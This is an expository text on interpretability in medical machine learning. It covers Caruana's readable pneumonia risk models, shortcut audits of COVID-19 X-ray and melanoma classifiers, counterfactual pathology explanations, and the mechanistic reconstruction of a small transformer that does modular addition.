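Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule, so this account depends on what Caruana and his colleagues wrote later. The doctors' explanation was a judgement that the data could not confirm, because none of the 46 items recorded how soon patients sought help or what treatment they received. The rule learner found the pattern, and the doctors supplied the cause from their experience, just as the physicians who wrote MYCIN's rules had to supply the reasons for them.

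Another possible explanation is that doctors who think asthma is dangerous admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise have sent home. The asthmatics in a database of hospital patients would then have been less ill on arrival, and the other 45 items might not fully reveal this. Similarly, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, reports 22 per cent lower odds of dying for asthmatics, and 27 per cent lower among patients in hospital, but this association does not identify the cause. Which explanation is right matters because asthmatics would be in much more danger at home than the records suggest if intensive care saved them, whereas the records would be a better guide if they were simply less ill.

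### A model made of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that they hoped would be as accurate as a neural network and as easy to correct as logistic regression. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. An additive model computes a separate score for each input and adds up the scores. The pairwise terms add further scores for selected pairs of inputs:

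g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), so that scores can be added while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the score for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the score for a pair, such as age and breathing rate.

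Logistic regression requires each fⱼ to be a straight line, but the additive model lets it take any shape that the training data support. The program builds each curve from many small decision trees, then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which together with the 46 single inputs gave the model 56 terms. The researchers drew each single-input term as a graph of score against input, and each pair as a map that uses colour for the score. A joint effect of two inputs, like A × B in model M earlier, would therefore have its own map if the program selected that pair, but the model cannot represent a joint effect of three.

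The graph for age is nearly flat at about −0.25 until 50, then climbs to about +0.35 at 85. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds a full point to the risk score, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The map for age and cancer shows that the risk from cancer is highest in the youngest adults, perhaps because some of them had had it since childhood.

### One patient's score

Suppose a 45-year-old with asthma arrives with pneumonia. The table's baseline and age scores are close to the real model's, its other scores are invented, and the remaining 51 terms count as zero.

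| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.25 |
| Asthma | −0.60 |
| Normal breathing rate | −0.30 |
| Normal blood urea | −0.35 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| Total | −3.60 |

The probability of death is 1 ÷ (1 + e^3.60), or 2.7 per cent. If the hospital treats everyone below 3 per cent at home, it sends this patient home.

A clinician who looks at the graph for asthma will see that the score drops for patients who have it. The clinician can repair the model by flattening the graph, which sets the term to zero. The total becomes −3.00, the risk rises to 4.7 per cent, and the hospital admits the patient. The clinician could also redraw the graph so that asthma adds 0.60, which would raise the risk to 8.3 per cent. Nothing else in the model has to change, because each graph contributes its score separately. The program also centres every graph so that its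 average over the training patients is zero, so flattening one doesn't change the average score.

The records contain no asthmatics who went without hospital care, though, so the clinician cannot use them to work out how far to raise the asthma score. The 0.60 has to come from medical judgement or other studies. Editing the graph makes this assumption visible and lets somebody take responsibility for it, but the accuracy of the redrawn graph still depends on the clinician's estimate.

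### Accuracy and other surprises

The researchers compared the additive models with logistic regression and with random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees. In a second test, they used a hospital's records of nearly 300,000 patients, with 3,956 inputs, to predict who would return within 30 days of going home. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
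|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones on the pneumonia data, though the differences were small. Part of its advantage over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into brackets for logistic regression, and when the researchers gave the additive model the same brackets, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. The comparison did not include a neural network, but Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, writes that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s.

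The model showed the expected asthma pattern. The 2015 paper also reports lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He said in the podcast that the model gave heart disease an even larger benefit than asthma. Someone who had a heart attack a year ago and wakes up with a strange feeling in the chest will be in an emergency department within the hour, and the staff will move that person to the front of the queue. The rule learner had not found the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. If the group had removed the asthma problem from the neural network in the 1990s and started to use it, the other patterns would probably have remained, as Caruana had feared.

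Other graphs also had odd shapes, not all of which the researchers could explain. The heart rate graph assigned the same risk to every value from 40 to 120, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients in that range. The database had recorded every normal or missing heart rate as zero, and 91 per cent of the patients had a zero. The 1997 paper mentions this convention in a note under a table, but the graph made it hard to overlook. In the graph for age, the risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, and doctors may treat people over 85 differently, but the researchers could not rule out chance.

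### A mistake for one purpose only

Caruana points out that an insurance company predicting how many of its customers will survive pneumonia should keep the asthma term, because asthmatics do survive more often under the care they normally get, and the company does not intend to change that care. The same term becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the model to decide who receives the care. Accuracy scores cannot reveal this danger, because the test patients received the same treatment as the training patients.

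The evidence supports using the model to predict who dies under normal care but not who would die at home, which is an example of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Caruana gives a purer example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a small daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records contain no patients who went without it, so no model can learn from them what would happen if the hospital stopped. He believes that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things of this sort. He offers no count to support this, but three or four turned up in the pneumonia data alone.

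### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start instead of opaque models with explanations attached. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote identifies her two main reasons. She thinks explanations produced after the fact are often unfaithful to the model and reveal little about how it works as a whole, and she denies that opaque models have to be more accurate.

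The pneumonia case supports her on both points. The graphs are the calculation itself, so they are necessarily faithful to it. Shapley values for an asthmatic patient might also have revealed that asthma lowered the network's risk estimate, but somebody would have had to examine such a patient, and the doctors would have had nothing to edit afterwards.

The evidence that additive models match black boxes in accuracy is weaker than the argument needs. The 2015 figures compare the additive model only with other models available at the time. In the interview, Caruana calls such models "just as accurate" as black boxes but gives no numbers. Grote accepts that this is an empirical claim that a new kind of model could refute. He adds that some of the opaque models' apparent lead may come from fitting benchmark data too closely, and that a slightly less accurate model may hold up better when used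 at another hospital.

His own defence of readable models is that clinicians need to know whether a model will work on their patients and when to overrule it, and a readable model can help with both if it is accurate enough. Whether a model will work on their patients is hard to judge if it might be relying on shortcuts, such as text markers on an X-ray.

### Correlated inputs, long models and images

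A readable model can still hide a dangerous inference if a relevant variable is missing from its data. Suppose the hospital deletes asthma from the records and trains the model again. Many asthmatics wheeze, and wheezing is another of the 46 inputs, so the new model could link wheezing to some of the lower risk it used to link to asthma. It would still underestimate the risk for these patients, but no asthma graph would show the error. Caruana therefore advises keeping such variables in the data during training and editing their graphs afterwards.

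Flattening the asthma graph does not remove the problem completely. When two inputs tend to occur together, the program can divide their joint effect between them in different ways, and Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing an input would change the graphs of others. If the graph for chronic lung disease includes part of the benefit of better care, that part stays in the model. Clinicians therefore have to look for related inputs, because a graph may not show the effect of one condition alone. The graphs describe the model's calculation exactly, but what they show about the causes of death from pneumonia is much less certain.

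Length can also make a model hard to inspect. A careful doctor could look through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the model for hospital returns has more than 4,000 terms. For that model, the researchers picked three patients and showed only the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Such a list is more trustworthy than one from LIME because it shows the numbers the model actually adds up, but it covers only one patient at a time. A pattern like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among the other terms.

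Additive models also need inputs that mean something on their own. A doctor can make sense of a graph of risk against age or temperature, but a graph of risk against the brightness of a single pixel in an X-ray would be useless. The same is true of a single word in a doctor's notes if its meaning depends on the words around it. Grote concludes that regression models and decision trees are unlikely to replace deep networks for reading medical images. He is more hopeful about hybrids, which build a readable part into a neural network.

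Grote's main example is a network for judging lumps in breast X-rays. Its developers used outlines drawn by radiologists to train it to compare the edge of a lump with typical examples, so a doctor can see which examples it matched. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that nobody had established how it compared with an unrestricted network, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making it readable. He would usually accept such a loss, because he prefers a model whose behaviour is reasonably well understood and stable to one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and "can go horribly wrong" under others.

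## Chest X-ray and skin-lesion classifiers: auditing what an image model relies on

Doctors could find the asthma rule in the pneumonia models because asthma was one of the inputs. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually, so it has no graph or rule in which a doctor could spot a mistake. Researchers can still alter an image and see whether the output changes. A laboratory at the University of Washington used this approach to audit classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and later ones that detect skin cancer.

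### Accuracy at other hospitals

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the X-rays of infected patients often came from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. In such datasets, any consistent difference between the collections, even the style of the lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

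Developers had tended to publish instructions for training their networks, not the networks themselves, so the team trained its own, DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. One dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from an American hospital. The other came from the Valencia region of Spain and had 1,596 X-rays of infected patients and 96,270 of uninfected ones.

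DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports that networks trained on the American dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the American images. Guessing scores 0.5, so both groups lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Nine other network designs, three of them built specially for COVID-19, had the same problem.

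The drop in accuracy remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They repeated the test this way to check whether the drop came from the disease being less visible in the Spanish X-rays. Scientific papers tend to show X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish hospitals had identified infected patients by laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

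### Saliency maps of the X-rays

To find out which cues the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influence an output. Their method, Expected Gradients, gradually blends a comparison image x′, here an X-ray of an uninfected patient, into the patient's own image x. At each stage it measures how much the output f would change if pixel i changed slightly, and multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The average over all stages and many comparison images is the pixel's importance, φᵢ:

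φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here α is the stage of the blend, from 0 for the comparison image to 1 for the patient's image, and E denotes the average.

Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. Others highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows from journal figures, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to diagnose COVID-19.

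Several developers had published saliency maps of their COVID-19 classifiers without reporting any such problem. According to DeGrave's thesis, each had shown maps for only one to three X-rays. The thesis recommends drawing maps for a large sample of patients, though this takes a lot of work and may require medical knowledge.

### Testing the maps themselves

A saliency map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that there is no real relationship between image and label to learn. In both cases, a faithful map should change a great deal.

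Some maps barely changed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing both tests. It also describes sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero from a network that could do no better than guess. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods with edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without any model or training. A doctor who expects the network to use the lungs could easily mistake an outline of them for an explanation.

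The tests have critics. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised version that uses composite images with several objects, so that maps from a trained network and a random one should highlight visibly different places. Some methods that failed the original tests passed this one, so a failure may partly reflect the test images. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

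### Editing the X-rays

In addition to using the maps, DeGrave and colleagues trained two generators, which are networks that alter images. One made X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected patients, and the other did the reverse. They trained each generator against a discriminator, a network that learned to tell altered images from real ones. They also trained the generators so that converting an image and then converting it back would restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

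The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite diagnosis, so most of the cues the classifiers used must have been among the changes. The result did not show which changes mattered, because the generators had learned how the two collections differed, not how the classifiers worked.

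The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test what the classifier relied on. They swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray and left everything else alone. The classifier had put the uninfected patient's chance of COVID-19 at about one in a million. The swap raised that estimate to almost exactly 50 per cent. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four of them raised the estimate more. The infected patient's estimate fell only from 99.995 to 98.8 per cent after the marker swap, so the marker was far from the only cue. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the infected patients' X-rays, raised the estimate from about 0.001 to 0.8 per cent. Further tests on a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the classifiers used both the markers and the shoulder position as shortcuts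 throughout the dataset.

Known shortcuts were still hard to remove. The researchers cropped the X-rays to the central 75 per cent to remove the markers and retrained the networks, but accuracy at other hospitals did not improve. They suspect that the networks switched to other shortcuts. Training on infected and uninfected patients from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period helped more. It raised AUROC on the American dataset from 0.70 to 0.80, with only about a twentieth as many training images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) also suggests that the data matter. It reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the infected and uninfected patients' images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

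Testing at another hospital can also fail to reveal that a classifier relies on cues other than disease. In both of the original datasets, COVID-19 was more common among men than women, and networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. A classifier trained on one dataset that used sex as a cue would therefore keep some of its accuracy on the other. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their classifiers' performance.

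### What a heat map leaves out

The markers were an easy case for saliency maps because they occupy their own corner of the image and there is no medical reason to use them. A highlighted mole is much harder to interpret because the classifier might be responding to the mole's darkness, its outline, the number of colours in it or the reflection of a lamp, all of which occupy the same pixels. The map also does not show how the classifier combines these features. Expected Gradients, like Shapley values, can give identical explanations for models M and N even though they combine their two factors differently.

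In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried three kinds of saliency map on a skin cancer classifier. They could conclude only that the classifier might be using the mole, and even that depended on the kind of map. They needed a method that would show which features of the mole mattered.

### Altering a mole until the output changes

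*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2023) examines five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps, and the researchers extracted the networks from the apps' installation files. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version was approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller reconstruction of the model that won a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that were not in their training data.

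The researchers used counterfactual images, which are realistic variations of a real image that change the classifier's output. They divided each classifier's output, from 0 for benign to 1 for malignant, into ten equal bands. A generator received a photograph and a target band and returned an altered photograph. Training penalized the generator if a discriminator could tell the altered photograph from a real one, if the classifier's output missed the target band, or if converting the altered photograph back did not restore the original. The classifier's weights stayed fixed throughout.

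The penalty for failing to restore the original image limits how much the generator can change. The method's inventors gave this penalty a weight of 100, but the researchers had to lower it to 3 before they could clearly see the changes. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection contained ordinary photographs and the other dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each generator took between a week and a month to train.

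For each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions, so a flaw that the generator added to every image would appear in both and not count as a difference.

The generator must also leave alone anything the classifier ignores. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on images without red dots, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training set. A generator built the original way changed the dots, which would have led an auditor to believe the classifier used them. This happened because its discriminator compared altered images only with real images that had received the target rating, which pushed the generator to copy whatever those images had in common. The researchers changed the discriminator to compare altered images with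 real images of all kinds, and the new generator left the dots alone.

### What the dermatologists named

Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible flaws. The researchers kept only originals with usable pairs from all five generators, leaving 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images. For each pair, the dermatologists judged which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, without knowing which version the classifier had rated malignant or which classifier was involved. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team then grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist around 24 hours.

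| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the mole | Usually towards melanoma | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the mole | Towards melanoma, mostly in SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
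| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs | At best a hint about where on the body the mole is |
| Pink tint across the image | Either way, depending on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
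| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | Unclear: shadow, camera settings or skin colour |

The audit identified the darkness of the mole most often for every classifier. Sullivan's case for trusting a melanoma classifier depended on the classifier using the mole, and the audit partly supports this. All five responded to features of the mole that dermatologists use, but they also responded to the surrounding skin and, in most cases, the colour of the light.

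Whether a feature raises or lowers a model's prediction matters as much as where the feature is in the image. ModelDerm, which had not been trained on dermoscopic images, rated darker moles in such images as more benign, while the other four classifiers rated them as more malignant. A heat map could highlight the same mole for all five classifiers without showing this difference.

Some cues are hard to classify as sound or unsound. Brown spots around a mole may indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. DeGrave's thesis cites a later study in which sun damage was more common around melanomas than around benign moles, so a classifier that treats the spots as a sign of melanoma may be using a real association. But some of the classifiers treated the spots as a sign that the mole was benign.

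The images also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma rated one benign mole as malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Scanoma rated another benign mole as malignant partly because the skin around it lacked a prominent net-like texture, which no dermatologist would count as a warning sign.

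### Checking the cues

The researchers wanted to change one cue at a time and measure the effect, as in the marker swap. For most cues, such as an irregular pigment network, no tool could reliably add the cue without changing anything else. They could change colour, so they shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's ratings more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' observations. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. White balance in a digital camera shifts colours in a similar way, so a change of phone could alter a patient's result.

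A similar test of brightness, meant to show whether darker skin pushed the ratings towards melanoma, was less successful. An earlier study had found that such classifiers perform worse on dark skin. The results of the brightness test varied with how the researchers changed the brightness. They found several ways skin colour might affect the outputs, but could not establish that it did.

These findings suggest that developers could look for unsound cues before paying for trials at several hospitals, and that regulators could require test images that vary in lighting, camera and skin colour. The study did not test whether counterfactual images would also help a doctor decide about a particular patient.

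### Cues the audit could miss

The audit can detect reliance only on features that the generator can change. Related networks have trouble changing the shape or size of objects, so the audit might have missed a classifier that relied on the size of the mole. It also gives little information about features that seldom appear in the images, such as stitches. Because the researchers discarded every original for which any of the five generators had failed, the results may not apply to images that are hard to alter convincingly.

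A generator can also change several things at once. ModelDerm rated one melanoma as benign, but rated a generated version with a lighter mole, redder skin and less hair as malignant. The red-dot test gives some reason to think that each change contributed, but comparing the two images does not show how much each one did, or whether redness matters only when the mole is also light. DeGrave acknowledges in the thesis that the method does not reveal such joint effects, which were what distinguished model M from model N.

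The dermatologists could only name cues they noticed and had words for, but networks can use patterns that no specialist knows about. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, for example, which ophthalmologists find very hard, and attempts to explain how have been only partly successful. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a cue was present and which way it shifted the output, but not on how often it occurred, so the frequencies are only a rough guide to how much each cue matters.

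The audit recovered a list of visible cues and the direction in which each one moves the output. This is much more than a heat map provides, and it describes a classifier's behaviour over many images, not just one. But the list does not include the quantities the network computes between the image and the output, so it is only a small part of a reconstruction.

### Causal tests in pathology

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) use terms from earlier work to distinguish two requirements for an explanation that are easy to confuse. An explanation is causally valid if changing the feature it highlights changes the model's output. Its "causability" is how well it fits established medical knowledge and helps an expert understand the case. An explanation can have either one without the other. The side markers on the chest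 X-rays had causal validity, since swapping them shifted the classifier's estimates, but no radiologist would accept them as evidence. An edge detector's outline of a tumour would seem plausible to an expert but would lack causal validity.

The usual test of causal validity is to cover the highlighted region and see whether the output changes. Innani and colleagues point out that a black square on a tissue slide does not resemble anything in real tissue, so the output may change because of the square rather than the missing region. Realistic counterfactual images avoid this problem.

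*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind called MoPaDi. A neural network compresses a small square of a tissue slide into 512 numbers. MoPaDi calculates which changes to those numbers would raise the classifier's score for a different diagnosis, and shifts them slightly in that direction. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, then generates an image of tissue that matches the new numbers.

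They applied it to a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, from the appearance of the tumour. Laboratories stain their slides differently, so the classifier might be using colour as a shortcut. To check, the researchers made two hybrids of each original image and its counterfactual, one with the original tissue structure and the new staining, and the other with the new structure and the original staining. They ran the classifier on both and divided the total change in its score between staining and structure, as Shapley values divide a risk between two factors. Most of the change came from structure. The division is approximate because no method separates stain from tissue perfectly. The classifier was also only moderately accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.73.

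Žigutytė and colleagues also ran the images through three other classifiers, each built on a different pretrained network, to check whether their scores moved in the same direction. This guards against changes that affect only one network. It protects less well against shortcuts, because all the classifiers learned from the same slides and could have picked up the same one. Three pathologists marked the changes they saw on a checklist of known features, which made their answers easy to compare but gave them less freedom than the dermatologists had to report something unexpected. Žigutytė and colleagues treat the images as evidence about the classifier, not about the biology of cancer, which needs separate evidence, and Sullivan makes the same point with the term "link uncertainty".

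A generated image can look realistic without being faithful. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study, found that eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual retinal scans from real ones. But the red dots in the skin study looked just as realistic after the generator had changed them for no good reason.

Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that set requirements for AI tests in cancer care. The panel considered accuracy, reliable reference diagnoses and good performance on new groups of patients essential, but explanations only desirable. This position is close to reliabilism, and good performance in trials at many hospitals would be strong evidence that a classifier is reliable. But the COVID-19 classifiers show why such trials might not be enough, since a cue like the patient's sex can predict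 the disease at every hospital in the trial without being a sign of it.

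## A small network that adds numbers: what a full reconstruction takes

The dermatologists who audited skin cancer classifiers could identify the cues that changed the output, but not the quantities the classifiers computed to produce it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such quantities by studying a trained network's weights and internal activity, and to work out which algorithm the network runs. They have made the most progress with very small networks, the best-known of which adds two numbers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs that network's inference pathway from input to output.

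If a full reconstruction is possible for any network, it should be possible for this one, because addition avoids some of the difficulties of the medical cases. Everyone agrees on the right answers, so link uncertainty hardly arises, and a computer can run through all 12,769 of the network's possible inputs in moments.

### The network

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and picks the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

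The network is a transformer, like a language model, but has only one layer. It first looks up a list of 128 learned values for each input number, called the number's embedding. An attention step then copies information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign. How much it copies depends on the numbers themselves, so this step can multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The result goes to 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of what it receives, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final grid of weights turns the neurons' outputs into the 113 scores.

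The network learned to treat numbers as points on a clock without being programmed to. The clue was that the values in its embeddings rose and fell in regular waves as the input went from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of values into waves of different frequencies. They found that the embeddings used only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and that the later parts of the network relied on five of those.

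### Addition as rotation

A wave of frequency k places the numbers around a circle, and each step from one number to the next turns through an angle of w = 2πk/113. The five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, therefore give five circles with the numbers in different orders. For each circle, the embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point, and the embedding of b contains the same for b. The attention step and the neurons then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

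cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. The network has added two numbers by adding two angles. The last grid of weights compares this point with the point for every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks where c equals a + b modulo 113. The network adds the scores from the five circles.

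On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.50. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.50 and a sine of −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which is the correct answer for 7 + 8 on a clock. The score for each answer c is cos(2π(15 − c)/12). The table shows this score and the score from a second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees.

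| Answer c | 30 degrees an hour | 150 degrees an hour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that using only one circle is imprecise, because the right answer only narrowly beats its neighbours. On a 113-hour clock with k = 1, the neighbours score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding a circle that arranges the numbers in a different order keeps the peak at the right answer, 3, and lowers the scores of the runners-up.

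Someone who remembers school trigonometry can check each of these steps and see why together they give the right sum. If the network really does compute this way, its computation is epistemically transparent to that person in Humphreys's sense.

### Taking the network apart

Nanda and colleagues tested the account mainly by ablation, which means removing part of a network, or replacing it with something simpler, and measuring how performance changes. They measured performance by loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer with high confidence. A network that scored all 113 answers equally would have a loss of about 4.7.

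| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the sine and cosine of w(a + b) in the neurons' output | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the five frequencies | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network depends on the parts that the reconstruction includes, and it performs slightly better without the rest.

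The weights fit too. A sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, ten waves in all, reproduce the last grid of weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. The evidence is weaker for the middle of the network, because the formulas for the 433 neurons came from fitting curves to the neurons' activity. They describe what the neurons output but don't explain how neurons that can only add their inputs and set negative totals to zero produce something like a product.

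The reconstruction also explained the network's grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on new pairs. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it did badly on new pairs until about pass 10,000, when its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how well earlier versions of the network did with only those frequencies, and how well they did without them. The clock algorithm had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs barely moved. The jump came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

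They could not have predicted when the jump would come, since their measurements needed the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later account by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. They used this account to correctly predict that a network could lose its general solution after learning it, or learn only a partial one.

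### A different algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. Their main comparison was between a network with ordinary attention and one whose attention step always copied the same amount from both numbers. Both networks added perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but the ordinary one used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the other used a method they call the Pizza.

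The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint is at 225 degrees, near the rim. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is directly opposite, at 45 degrees. Every other pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. So the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, like choosing a pair of opposite pizza slices. It can do this using absolute values, which neurons that cut off at zero can easily produce, without multiplying the inputs.

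The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network therefore cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10, using this circle. The Pizza's scores have an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides.

That gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. The constant-attention network's score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Restricted to its three main circles, this network got 91.4 per cent of sums right, while the ordinary network still got all of them.

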